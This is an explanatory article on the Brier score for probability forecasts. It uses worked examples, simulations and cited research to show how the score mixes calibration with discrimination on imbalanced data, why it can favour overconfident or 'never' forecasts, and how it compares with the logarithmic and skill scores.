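# Why the Brier score can mislead about calibration on imbalanced data, and when it rewards overconfident probabilities

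## What does the Brier score measure, and what is calibration?

The Brier score measures how good a set of probability forecasts was by averaging the squared differences between the forecast probabilities and the actual outcomes. Lower is better. Weather services, medical statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it, and so does Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting tournament, as Waghmare and Ziegel mention in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). Many users interpret the score as a measure of calibration, which is whether events forecast at 20%, for example, happen about 20% of the time. They often do so on imbalanced data too, where one of two outcomes is rare, as with fraud, machine faults and many diseases. Testing that interpretation requires a few definitions and some short algebra.

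### Scoring a probability

A probability forecast is a number p between 0 and 1 that represents how likely an event is. Each case is coded 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. On imbalanced data, the event is by convention the uncommon outcome, or rare class, and the other outcome is the common class. The base rate, π, is the share of all cases in which the event happens. If 30 of 1,000 payments are fraudulent, π is 0.03.

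Write y for the outcome, 1 or 0. The Brier score is then the mean of (p − y)² over all cases. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.8 on Monday, 0.3 on Tuesday and 0.1 on Wednesday, and it rains on Monday and Wednesday. The squared errors are

- Monday: (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04
- Tuesday: (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09
- Wednesday: (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81

and their mean is 0.94 / 3, or about 0.31. Wednesday alone supplies most of the total, because squaring makes one large error cost far more than several small ones. The possible scores run from 0 to 1, and a forecaster who says 0.5 every time gets exactly 0.25 whatever the weather does.

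The score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) wanted a scheme that would not tempt forecasters to state probabilities they did not believe. He added up the squared errors for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores are twice the modern ones. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19, or 0.095 on today's scale. A forecast of 30% on every occasion would have scored 0.21 on today's scale.

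### Calibration and discrimination

Forecasts are calibrated if, among the cases given a probability p, the event happens in a fraction p of them. According to *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008), over many occasions it should rain on a fraction p of those with a forecast at or near p, apart from chance variation. Meteorologists call this property reliability. It applies to groups of forecasts and has no meaning for a single case, since a day with a 10% forecast turns out either wet or dry.

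Brier's paper includes a check of this kind, on 85 rain forecasts sorted into five bands. It rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, and only half the time when it was 80% or above. The forecaster clearly had some skill, because rain was much more common after high forecasts than after low ones, but the high forecasts were too high.

That forecaster had some discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate cases with a high chance of the event from cases with a low one. A forecaster who states the base rate for every case is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish one case from another, as Ferrer and Ramos note in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024). Forecasts can also discriminate perfectly and still be uncalibrated, an older observation that Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues repeat in *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015). For example, if someone says 0.6 before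 every event and 0.4 before every non-event, the forecasts separate the two kinds of case perfectly, but the event always happens after a forecast of 0.6 and never after 0.4.

A statistician can correct poor calibration after the forecasts are made. In the last example, anyone who notices the pattern can relabel 0.6 as 1 and 0.4 as 0. No relabelling helps a forecaster who always states the base rate. Zhu and Ebert similarly say that statistical correction of weather models can in principle always enforce reliability but cannot add the ability to tell cases apart.

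Two kinds of miscalibration are easy to confuse. A forecast is overconfident if it is closer to 0 or 1 than the observed frequency justifies, and inflated if it is above the observed frequency of the rare class. For a rare event, the two errors are often in opposite directions, because an overconfident forecast is usually too low.

| Forecast | Observed frequency | Overconfident? | Inflated? |
|---|---|---|---|
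| 0.01 | 0.05 | yes | no |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | no | yes |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | no | no |

A crisp forecast is exactly or nearly 0 or 1, such as a statement that a payment is fraudulent. Crisp forecasts can be calibrated. If the forecaster can tell every fraud from every honest payment, 0 and 1 are the calibrated answers. Identifying a crisp forecast requires no outcome data, but identifying overconfidence does. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) makes this distinction in general terms. It describes sharpness, the concentration of the forecasts, as a property of the forecasts alone, and calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes.

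### Why the truth scores best on average

A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probability. According to Waghmare and Ziegel, John McCarthy first stated this condition clearly in 1956. The Brier score is strictly proper.

Let q be the true probability of the event in some case, given the information available, and let the forecaster state p. With probability q the event happens and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q it does not, and the squared error is p². The expected score is therefore

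q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q − 2pq + p².

Adding and subtracting q² turns the right-hand side into

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change q(1 − q), which comes from the event's uncertainty and remains even when the forecaster knows q exactly. The other term, (p − q)², is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the forecaster reports q, and any other report raises it by the square of the error. Hoessly (2025) gives the same result in *On Misconceptions About the Brier Score in Binary Prediction Models*, a commentary for clinical researchers, and stresses that this increase does not depend on q. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the expected score whether the event is common or rare.

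If q = 0.3, forecasting 0.3 gives an expected score of 0.21, forecasting 0 gives 0.30, and forecasting 1 gives 0.70. Brier made this point when he wrote that a forecaster who tries to beat the system by "putting down only zeros and unities" without the skill to justify them fools only himself.

Many reasonable-looking scores are not strictly proper. Hoessly lists the mean absolute error, the average absolute difference between p and y, as one example. When q = 0.3, predicting 0.3 gives an expected absolute error of 0.42, while predicting 0 gives only 0.30. A forecaster scored this way minimizes expected error by predicting 0 for every event with a probability below 0.5. The squaring in the Brier score removes this incentive.

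Strict propriety concerns average scores, so a worse forecast can still win on a single day. If the true chance of rain is 0.3 and the day is dry, a forecast of 0 scores 0, which beats the 0.09 for a forecast of 0.3. This kind of luck can last in a small sample but averages out over many cases, and no forecaster with the same information can expect to beat one who states the true probabilities.

The property is much less useful for comparing two forecasters who are both wrong. In expectation, the Brier score ranks them only by their squared distance from the true probability. If q is 0.3, forecasts of 0.5 and 0.1 both have an expected score of 0.25, although the first overstates the risk and the second understates it. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. The logarithmic score, which is minus the logarithm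 of the probability given to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper, but it ranks 0.5 ahead of 0.1, with expected scores of about 0.69 and 0.76 (lower is better here too).

A symmetry requirement can justify the use of squared distance. Gneiting and Raftery cite a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage, which implies that if a proper rule for a yes-or-no event gives the same penalty for forecasting p when the true probability is q as for forecasting q when the true probability is p, the penalty must be proportional to (p − q)². The Brier score is therefore the only proper score with that symmetry, apart from changes of scale, though a user may not want the symmetry.

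### Splitting the score into parts

Outside simulations nobody knows q. What an analyst can observe is c, the share of cases in which the event happened among all those given the same forecast p. The algebra carries over unchanged. Within such a group a share c of the cases has squared error (1 − p)² and the rest have p², so the group's average score is c(1 − c) + (p − c)². Averaging over all cases gives

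Brier score = mean of (p − c)² + mean of c(1 − c).

The first term measures miscalibration. It is zero when every forecast matches the event's observed frequency among the cases given that forecast, and it grows with the square of the mismatch. The second term, which is the rest of the score, is small when the forecasts sort the cases into groups where the event nearly always or nearly never happens, so good discrimination lowers it. It is also small when the event is rare throughout, whatever the forecaster's skill.

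For example, a forecaster gives 80 of 100 cases a probability of 0.1, and the event happens in 4 of them, so c = 0.05. The other 20 get 0.4, and the event happens in 6, so c = 0.3. Both forecasts are too high. The calibration part is 0.8 × 0.05² + 0.2 × 0.1² = 0.004. The second part is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.080. The Brier score is their sum, 0.084, and less than a twentieth of it comes from the calibration part.

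The three-part form that textbooks usually print dates from 1973, when the meteorologist Allan Murphy published *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973):

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability is the calibration part, and despite its name, lower values are better. Uncertainty is π(1 − π), which depends only on the base rate. Resolution is the mean of (c − π)², which measures how much the frequencies that follow different forecasts differ from the base rate. The formula subtracts resolution, so higher values are better. Murphy in effect split the second term above, the mean of c(1 − c), into uncertainty minus resolution.

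Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that each part is also a difference between the scores of real or imaginary forecasters. In the example, the base rate is 10 in 100, and a forecaster who said 0.1 for every case would have scored 0.090, which is the uncertainty. A forecaster who kept the same two groups but replaced 0.1 and 0.4 with the observed 0.05 and 0.3 would have scored 0.080. The resolution is the difference between 0.090 and 0.080, or 0.010, and the reliability is the difference between the actual score of 0.084 and the corrected 0.080, or 0.004.

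The parts add up exactly to the Brier score only when the cases in a group share the same forecast. Most classifiers give nearly every case its own value, so analysts have to group similar values into bins and use each bin's average. Siegert notes that the parts then generally don't add up to the score of the original forecasts, because binning has replaced those forecasts with coarser ones.

### The warning

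A posterior is a classifier's estimated probability of a class, given the features of the case. The stratified Brier score is the Brier score computed separately for cases where the event happened and cases where it did not.

*Reviving Threshold-Moving* (Collell, Prelec and Patil, 2016) compared classifiers on 36 imbalanced data sets and warned that the "(stratified) Brier score" can mislead about calibration, because the Brier score "prefers crisp posteriors" and falls when probabilities are overestimated. The parentheses are in the original and make it unclear whether the warning is about the ordinary or the stratified score. The journal version, *A simple plug-in bagging ensemble based on threshold-moving* (2018), applies the warning to the stratified score.

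## Does a lower Brier score mean better calibration?

No, a model can have a lower Brier score than another on the same cases and still be worse calibrated, because the score also depends on discrimination. An invented example with a rare event shows how large this effect can be.

### Four models, one set of cases

Imagine 10,000 cases that include 100 events, so the base rate is 1%. Four models forecast all of them.

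- Model A gives every case a probability of 1%.
- Model B gives 100 cases a probability of 100%, and 60 of them are events. It gives the other 9,900 cases 0%, but they include the remaining 40 events.
- Model C sorts the cases into the same two groups as B, but its forecasts are the observed frequencies: 60% for the first group and 0.4% (40 in 9,900) for the second.
- Model D gives 1,000 cases 9%, and 90 of them are events. It gives the other 9,000 cases 0.11%, and they include the remaining 10 events.

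A, C and D are perfectly calibrated. B is overconfident in both groups, and its forecasts of certainty fail 40% of the time.

B's forecasts are all 0 or 1, so each has a squared error of 0 or 1. B wrongly flags 40 cases and misses 40 events, so its score is 80 / 10,000 = 0.0080. A's squared error is 0.99² for each of the 100 events and 0.01² for each of the other 9,900 cases. These add up to 99, for a score of 99 / 10,000 = 0.0099.

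C and D are calibrated, so their scores are just the mean of c(1 − c), where c is the event's frequency in each group:

- C: 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.99 × 0.00404 × 0.99596 = 0.0064
- D: 0.1 × 0.09 × 0.91 + 0.9 × 0.00111 × 0.99889 = 0.0092

The table splits each score into its calibration part and the rest.

| Model | Forecasts | Calibration part | The rest | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 60% or 0.4% | 0 | 0.0064 | 0.0064 |
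| B | 100% or 0% | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.0080 |
| D | 9% or 0.11% | 0 | 0.0092 | 0.0092 |
| A | 1% for all | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |

B has a lower Brier score than A and D, even though it is the only one of the four models with any calibration error. A lower score therefore doesn't always mean better calibration.

### Why the overconfident model wins

Nearly all of B's calibration error comes from the 100 cases it flagged. Its forecast of 1 for these cases is 0.4 above the observed frequency. They make up 1% of the total, so they add 0.01 × 0.4² = 0.0016 to the error. In the large group, the forecast is off by only 0.004, which adds a negligible amount.

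B makes up for this by separating the cases well. A puts every case in one group with an event rate of 1%, while B has a small group where the event happens 60% of the time and a large one where it almost never does. This separation lowers the second part of the score by 0.0035, from 0.0099 to 0.0064, and B's overconfidence adds back 0.0016. D gains only 0.0007 over A. Its high-risk group contains more events than B's, 90 against 60, but is ten times as large, so the event is still unlikely within it. Other measures of discrimination could favor D, but squared error favors B's more concentrated group.

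If B won because of its overconfidence, then toning its forecasts down would hurt it. The opposite happens. C has exactly the same information as B and less extreme forecasts, and it has the best score of the four. The direction of B's error doesn't matter either. Suppose a model used B's two groups and forecast 0.4% for the large one and p for the 100 flagged cases. Its score would be

0.0064 + 0.01 × (p − 0.6)².

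A forecast of 20% is 40 points too low and a forecast of 100% is 40 points too high, but both score 0.0080. Any p from 8% to 100% beats D, and any p from 1% to 100% beats A. If a model separates out a small group with a high event rate, almost any high forecast for that group gives it a better Brier score than a calibrated model that doesn't separate out the group.

A crisp model still loses if it is wrong too often. Suppose k of B's 100 flagged cases were events. B would then have 100 − k false alarms and 100 − k missed events, and it would beat A only if these added up to less than 99, which requires k to be at least 51. With 51, B would win narrowly even though 49% of the cases it flagged as certain events were not events. With 50, it would lose. A crisp model therefore needs considerable discrimination to win this comparison, because more than half of its alarms must be right when the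 base rate is only 1%.

Better discrimination does not always give a lower Brier score either. The forecaster from the previous section who gives 0.6 to every event and 0.4 to every non-event would score 0.16 on these cases, about sixteen times A's score. On balanced data, the same forecaster would beat the base-rate forecast, which scores 0.25.

Collell and colleagues warn that the Brier score "prefers crisp posteriors". Comparing B with C shows that the plain score has no such preference, although comparing B with A or D seems to confirm the warning.

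A lower Brier score means better calibration when two sets of forecasts sort the cases into the same groups and differ only in the probabilities they assign to those groups. This condition holds when a developer compares one model's forecasts before and after changing only those probabilities, but usually not when comparing two different models.

### Hoessly's five misconceptions

Hoessly lists the idea that a low Brier score indicates good calibration as one of five misconceptions in clinical research:

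1. *A score of 0 means a perfect model.* A model scores 0 only if all its forecasts are exactly 0 or 1 and all are right. In medicine that is more likely a sign of an error or of overfitting, in which a model has learned the quirks of its own data.
2. *The model with the lower score is better.* This fails across data sets. In Hoessly's simulations, an osteoporosis model with a deliberate bias scored 0.064, while a perfect model of who smokes scored 0.168. Osteoporosis is simply rarer, at 7% of people against 26%.
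3. *A low score indicates good calibration.*
4. *A score near that of the base-rate forecast means a useless model.* If most patients' true risks are similar, even perfect forecasts can do little better. For osteoporosis, perfect forecasts typically beat the base rate by only 0.011.
5. *Reasonable forecasts cannot score worse than the base rate.* In small samples they can, by chance. Hoessly drew true risks evenly from 0 to 20% for 300 patients, and perfect forecasts scored worse than the observed base rate in 6% of simulated samples.

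Hoessly tested the third misconception with a simulation in which the true probabilities are known. Each of 5,000 runs had 1,000 cases. The program drew a true probability for each case evenly between 0 and 1, and then drew the outcome with that probability. It scored three sets of forecasts:

- perfect forecasts, equal to the true probabilities
- biased forecasts, each 0.1 too high
- noisy forecasts, each 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low, depending on a virtual coin toss

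Forecasts below 0 were set to 0, and those above 1 were set to 1. Hoessly also recorded how much the average forecast exceeded the share of cases in which the event happened, a basic check of calibration. The table gives the median over all runs.

| Forecasts | Average forecast minus event rate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0.166 |
| Biased | 0.095 | 0.176 |
| Noisy | 0 | 0.176 |

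The squared penalty doesn't depend on the direction of an error, so the biased and noisy forecasts have the same score, even though only the biased ones are too high on average.

The two sets differ even more than the averages suggest. Among cases with a forecast of 50%, all those in the biased set have a true probability of 40%, so the event happens 40% of the time. In the noisy set, half have a true probability of 40% and half have 60%, so the event happens 50% of the time, as forecast. The noisy forecasts are therefore calibrated except near 0 and 1, and their main fault is that they mix cases with different risks. The algebra from the previous section puts the total penalty at about 0.0093 for both sets. Calibration error accounts for almost all of that penalty in the biased set, but only about 0.0013 of it in the noisy set. Two models can thus have equal scores when one is systematically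 wrong and the other is close to calibrated.

The score also detects bias poorly in a single sample. In 95% of the runs, the perfect forecasts scored between 0.154 and 0.179, so an analyst who saw only a score of 0.176 could not tell whether the forecasts were biased or the score was high by chance.

Hoessly repeated the exercise with a rarer event, using osteoporosis risks from a model fitted to a US health survey. Perfect forecasts had a median Brier score of 0.054 and biased forecasts 0.064. The bias raised the average forecast to about 17% for an outcome that affects 7% of people, but the biased model still scored about as well as a forecast of 7% for everyone, which scored 0.065.

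In this version the noisy forecasts scored better than the biased ones, at 0.061, and were 0.03 too high on average. Hoessly does not discuss the difference, but the cut-off at 0 accounts for it. Many people have a true risk below 10%, so a forecast that should have been 0.1 too low could fall only to 0. This makes the downward errors smaller than the upward ones, which raises the average forecast and lowers the Brier score.

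### Where the misreading appears

Software documentation has spread the misreading. Many users meet the Brier score through scikit-learn, a widely used Python library for machine learning. In older releases, the reference page for its *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* function stated that the lower the score, "the better the predictions are calibrated". Two sentences later, it described the score as made up of "refinement loss and calibration loss", where refinement means discrimination. The second statement contradicts the first, but a reader who did not know the term "refinement" would hardly notice.

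By version 1.0, the developers had dropped this claim from scikit-learn's *sklearn.metrics.brier_score_loss* but kept the remark about the two losses. That version's user guide, scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, cautions that a lower score "does not always mean a better calibrated model". The later edition of the guide adds that a model with a lower score can be worse calibrated but have much more discriminatory power, for example because it uses many more features. This is how Model B compares with Model A. The version 1.7 page, scikit-learn's *brier_score_loss*, calls the score strictly proper and makes no claim about calibration.

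Some research papers, including work on imbalanced data, still treat a lower Brier score as a sign of better calibration. In *Training over a Distribution of Hyperparameters for Enhanced Performance and Adaptability* (2024), Lieberman, Ravindran and colleagues trained image classifiers for rare conditions such as melanoma, with settings that a user can change after training. Lowering one setting greatly reduced the Brier score, which they equated with improved calibration, and their appendix states that lower scores indicate better calibration in general.

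Lieberman and colleagues may well be right about their own classifier. The setting pushes the model toward the rare class, so high values tend to inflate the rare-class probabilities, and lowering it should bring them down. But they also report that its most extreme values somewhat lowered AUC, a measure of discrimination that gives the chance that the model ranks a random event above a random non-event. Discrimination was therefore changing along with the score, and they would have needed a separate measure of calibration to know how much of the improvement came from better calibration.

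*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025), which covers 82 metrics, describes low Brier scores as meaning that a model is well calibrated, although it has just explained that the score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty. It also acknowledges that scores calculated case by case reach their best value only when a classifier is fully confident and always right, so a calibrated model of uncertain outcomes cannot reach that value.

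Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025), in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, interpret a Brier score of 0 as perfect calibration and 1 as complete miscalibration, and add that the score combines calibration with accuracy. Their interpretation is correct at these two extremes, because a score of 0 requires every forecast to be exactly 0 or 1 and right, which is calibrated, and a score of 1 requires every forecast to be exactly 0 or 1 and wrong. It is incorrect for scores in between, because a perfectly calibrated model can score anywhere from 0 to 0.25, depending on how uncertain the events are and how well the model tells them apart. Lane is also an author of this paper, so the two examples are not independent.

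Hoessly cites six clinical publications from 2001 to 2025 for statements that might reinforce one or another of the misconceptions. Six cases are too few to show how common the mistake is. Hoessly credits a 2010 paper by the statistician Kaspar Rufibach with pointing out that a lower Brier score does not imply better calibration.

### In defense of a mixed score

The Brier score can still be a good measure of forecasts overall. Ferrer and Ramos argue that an overall score should combine calibration and discrimination, and that researchers are wrong to judge a model's probabilities by a measure of calibration alone. In their view, calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for forecasts to be useful. For example, Model A is perfectly calibrated but cannot help anyone decide which cases to investigate. Model B is miscalibrated, but investigating its 100 flagged cases will find 60 of the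 events.

They also object to the common practice of reporting a calibration measure alongside a separate measure such as accuracy. If one model is better calibrated and the other is more accurate, readers cannot tell from the two measures which model to use. A proper score lets them choose because it puts both qualities on one scale.

Ferrer and Ramos illustrate this with simulated data in which 60% of cases belong to one class and 40% to the other. They made a perfectly calibrated classifier overconfident by doubling the logarithms of its probabilities and rescaling them to add up to 1, which turns a forecast of 80% into one of 94%. They compared it with a calibrated classifier on a harder version of the task, where the two classes overlap more. The overconfident classifier had the better Brier score, even though the classes were nearly equal in size, so a miscalibrated model can score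 better without a rare event. But the two classifiers tied on the logarithmic score, so how overconfident a model can be and still beat a calibrated one depends on which proper score is used.

They found similar cases among real systems. They divided each system's logarithmic score by that of the base-rate forecast, so lower is better and 1 is no better than the base rate. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, a neural network called RepVgg-a2 scored 0.092 without recalibration, even though about a fifth of that was due to miscalibration. An older network, Resnet-20, scored 0.101 after recalibration. RepVgg-a2 without recalibration also led to decisions with lower total error costs under all three sets of costs they tried, although under one the difference was tiny (0.309 against 0.311).

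Miscalibration can also give a model with very good discrimination a bad score. One speech system in the same study scored 1.966, about twice as bad as predicting the base rate, but 0.008 after recalibration. Discarding the system because of its first score would have meant losing near-perfect discrimination. An analyst has to assess discrimination and calibration separately to see this, and Ferrer and Ramos recommend measuring calibration during development for this purpose.

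However, they also argue that reporting a system's calibration has no practical role if nobody can change the system. That is harder to accept. Suppose a bank buys Model B and cannot alter it. An analyst who trusts its 100% forecasts might block a customer's account without checking, and would be wrong four times in ten. An analyst who knows that these forecasts come true 60% of the time can read every 100% as 60%, and will then have Model C's forecasts without changing the software. The Brier score of 0.0080 does not show that this correction is needed.

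## Why does the score barely punish a forecaster who says a rare event will never happen?

The Brier score penalizes a forecast for how many percentage points it is from the true probability, regardless of how many times too high or too low it is. The error adds its square to the expected score, so a forecast of 0 adds q² when the true probability is q. For an event with a 1% chance, that is 0.0001, the same amount a forecast of 2% would add.

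When the true risk is 1%, few users would treat forecasts of 2% and 0 as equal errors, because the first doubles a small risk while the second rules out something that will happen in one case in a hundred. On the 10,000 cases from the previous section, a forecaster who always says "never" misses all 100 events and scores 100 / 10,000 = 0.0100. Model A, which gives every case the correct average risk of 1%, scores 0.0099.

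The Brier score often penalizes overstating a small risk more than denying it. If an event has a true probability q below 50%, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than any forecast above 2q. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) point this out for earthquakes in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*. Their example uses a true probability of 0.1%, similar to one estimate of the chance of a large earthquake near the Italian city of L'Aquila in the days before one struck there. In that case, a forecast of 0 has a better expected score than a forecast of 0.3%, although only the second gives any warning.

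### When "never" beats 25%

Hoessly gives an example with larger numbers, in which an event has a true probability of 10%, one model predicts 0%, and another predicts 25%. Forecasting the true probability would give an expected score of 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The first model's error adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.100, and the second's adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of 0.1125. The first model therefore scores better, even though it gives the event no chance of happening.

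Hoessly takes the example from Jewson (2004), *The problem with the Brier score*, a paper addressed to meteorologists. Jewson argues that the score gives counterintuitive results even in simple, idealized cases. He also gives the example of an event with a chance of 1 in 1,000, where a forecast of 0 scores better than any forecast above 2 in 1,000. He recommends replacing the Brier score with the likelihood, which is the probability that the forecasts together gave to what happened. For independent cases, the likelihood is the product of the probabilities given to the actual outcomes, so a single event after a forecast of 0 makes it zero, however good the other forecasts were.

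Later work on scoring rules suggests one reply, which is that the score is strictly proper, so the correct forecast of 10% still has a better expected score than either 0% or 25%. Hoessly also counts it as an advantage that the forecast closer to the truth always has the better expected score, which here favors 0% over 25%. The second argument shows that the score is consistent, but it relies on the assumption that distance in percentage points is the right measure of closeness, which Jewson disputes. Hoessly concedes that a human judge might think 25% is the better forecast.

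The second reply is that the right penalty depends on how the forecasts are used. Serafini and colleagues suggest that the Brier score may suit uses where overconfidence does little harm, and that another score may be better if the forecasts trigger public alarms, where overconfidence can lead to deaths. In the 10% example, someone who acts on any risk above 5% is better served by the forecast of 25%, and someone who acts only above 20% is better served by 0. Jewson's example therefore shows that a user who worries about missed rare events should not rely on the Brier score alone, but it does not show that the score is wrong for every user.

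### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score ranks forecasts in the same order as the likelihood. If a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0 and it happens, the penalty is infinite, because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. The table shows how much several wrong forecasts add to each expected score when the true probability is 1%.

| Forecast | Added to the Brier score | Added to the logarithmic score |
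|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00010 | infinite |
| 0.001% | 0.00010 | 0.059 |
| 0.1% | 0.00008 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 0.00010 | 0.003 |
| 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The Brier penalty hardly changes between forecasts of 0.1% and 0, although only a forecast of 0 rules the event out. If the event happens, the logarithmic penalty grows without limit as the forecast approaches 0. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, attributes the difference to how sensitive each score is to small errors. The Brier score is equally sensitive at every true probability, while the logarithmic score becomes much more sensitive near 0 and 1. A forecast that is one percentage point too high adds about 16 times as much to the logarithmic score when the true probability is 1% as when it is 50%.

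That sensitivity is the main argument for the logarithmic score when events are rare. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends it for anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities, because it gives forecasters a reason to think hard before they state such a probability. MacKay also argues from betting that an infinite penalty is accurate, since a gambler who stakes everything on an outcome that doesn't occur goes bankrupt.

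Another argument for the logarithmic score is that it depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened. MacKay shows why this matters with an imaginary football match that Brazil wins. One forecaster gave a Brazilian win 50%, a draw 30% and a loss 20%. Another gave them 55%, 45% and 0%. The second gave more probability to what happened, but the first has the better Brier score because that score also depends on how the remaining probability is divided. *In favor of logarithmic scoring* (McCutcheon, 2019) bases its philosophical case on the logarithmic score being the only proper score without this dependence. The argument doesn't apply to yes-or-no events, where the probability of one outcome fixes the probability of the other.

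The infinite penalty is also the main argument against the logarithmic score. If a model gives a probability of 0 to one event among 10,000 cases, its average score is infinite, however good its other forecasts are. Serafini and colleagues mention a similar complaint about likelihood-based comparisons of earthquake models, which a few observations can dominate. Analysts often avoid infinite scores by setting a minimum probability. *Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a set of test environments for AI forecasters, uses 0.1%. This brings back some of the leniency that the logarithmic score is supposed to remove. With that minimum and a true probability of 1%, a forecast of "never" still beats every forecast above about 3.7% on average, compared with every forecast above 2% under the Brier score.

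The logarithmic score also treats the two directions of error differently. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proves that if two forecasts miss the true probability by the same amount in opposite directions, the one closer to 50% has the better logarithmic score. For a rare event, that is the forecast that overstates the probability. This may suit someone who fears missed events but may not suit someone who has to pay for each false alarm.

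A third option is a score that treats the event and its absence differently, such as the one MacKay describes for earthquakes. A forecaster who gives an earthquake probability p always receives a reward of 1 − p, plus the logarithm of p, which is negative, if an earthquake happens. The expected reward is highest when p equals the true probability, so the score is strictly proper. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the reward by almost a tenth if no earthquake happens, but makes the loss far smaller if one does.

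### Why every score is close to zero

A forecaster who states the base rate for every case scores π(1 − π), and this number shrinks with the base rate:

- base rate 50%: 0.25
- base rate 10%: 0.09
- base rate 1%: 0.0099
- base rate 0.1%: 0.0010

A useful forecaster should do better than this, so π(1 − π) is a rough ceiling for sensible models. Hoessly proves that the expected score of perfect forecasts never exceeds the ceiling calculated from the average true risk, and equals it only when every case has the same risk. When the base rate is 1%, sensible models therefore score between 0 and about 0.01, so a report that rounds to two decimal places may give the same score to a useless model and an excellent one.

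The ceiling also makes fixed grades for Brier scores misleading. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), which tests AI models on prediction-market questions, describes 0.20 as "good calibration" and 0.33 as poor calibration. But if only 10% of the questions resolved "yes", a forecaster who said 10% every time would score 0.09 without knowing anything about the individual questions, and one who said "no" every time would score 0.10.

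For the same reason, scores from data with different base rates are not comparable, as the osteoporosis and smoking models showed. *Identifiability of Neologism Dynamics from Aggregate Corpus Counts* (2026) forecasts whether a new word will appear at least once in a given community and year. The forecasts scored 0.067, but the word appeared in 90.2% of cases, so a constant forecast of 90.2% would have scored 0.088. In a second experiment, with a wrongly specified model, the score rose to 0.115, but the base rate was also lower. The paper concludes that comparing the raw scores overstates how much calibration worsened and understates how much information was lost.

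Brier scores from two data sets may not be comparable even when the base rates are equal. In one of Hoessly's simulations, the true risks were spread evenly between 0 and 1, each forecast had a random error of up to 20 percentage points, and the median score was 0.179. In another, the forecasts were perfect but the true risks clustered around 50%, and the median score was 0.200. The event happened half the time in both, but the outcomes in the second were harder to predict.

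### What the skill score repairs

The usual remedy is the Brier skill score, which Jolliffe and Stephenson define as

skill = 1 − (Brier score / Brier score of a reference forecast).

The reference is normally the base-rate forecast. A skill score of 0 means the model matches the reference, 1 means its Brier score is 0, and a negative score means it is worse than the reference. In the running example, the reference is Model A.

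| Forecaster | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0064 | 0.36 |
| B | 0.0080 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.0092 | 0.07 |
| A | 0.0099 | 0 |
| "Never" | 0.0100 | −0.01 |

The skill score makes differences between small raw scores easier to see and shows whether a model is better than no model. But it divides every score on the same data by the same number, so it cannot change the models' ranking, and the overconfident Model B still beats the calibrated Model D. A forecaster who says the event will never happen is still only 1% worse than one who always states the base rate.

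The Brier skill score is also only a partial remedy for comparisons across data sets because, as MacKay notes, rescaling the score rescales the penalty for errors too. If all forecasts are 10 percentage points too high, the Brier score rises by 0.01 whatever the base rate. But the skill score falls by 0.04 when the base rate is 50%, 0.11 when it is 10%, and 1.01 when it is 1%. The last drop is enough to take a perfect skill score of 1 below 0, which is the score for always forecasting the base rate.

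A low skill score may mean only that the event is hard to predict. In Hoessly's simulations, even perfect forecasts had a typical skill score of about 0.13 for smoking and 0.17 for osteoporosis.

The skill score is not strictly proper if its reference uses the base rate of the same cases it scores, as MacKay warns. When events are rare, a sample with unusually few events has an unusually small reference score, so errors in that sample count for more. A forecaster judged by the skill score can therefore gain a little by reporting probabilities slightly lower than they believe. The effect shrinks as the sample grows, and using a base rate fixed in advance, such as one from earlier years, avoids it.

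### Luck when events are few

So far the comparison has concerned expected scores. In a real sample, "never" can beat the exact truth. Suppose that n cases each have a true probability of q, and that k events happen. The forecaster who says "never" scores k/n. The one who says q scores

(k/n)(1 − q)² + (1 − k/n)q² = k/n − 2q(k/n) + q².

The second score is higher, and so worse, when q² > 2q(k/n), or k < nq/2. The expected number of events is nq, so a forecast of "never" scores better whenever fewer than half of the expected events occur.

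When the true probability is 1%, one event is expected in 100 cases. A forecast of 0% then gets a better Brier score than a forecast of 1% only if no events occur, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power of 100, or 37%. In 1,000 cases, ten events are expected, and the 0% forecast scores better if four or fewer occur, which has a probability of about 3%. In 10,000 cases, the probability that the 0% forecast scores better is below one in a million. How reliably the score favors the correct forecast depends on the number of events rather than the number of cases, so a test set of 1,000 cases can be small if the event is rare.

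The logarithmic score is also subject to this kind of luck. If no event occurs, a forecast of "never" gets a perfect score, so with 100 cases it beats the true probability 37% of the time. But a single event makes its score infinitely bad, so with 1,000 cases it wins only about 0.004% of the time.

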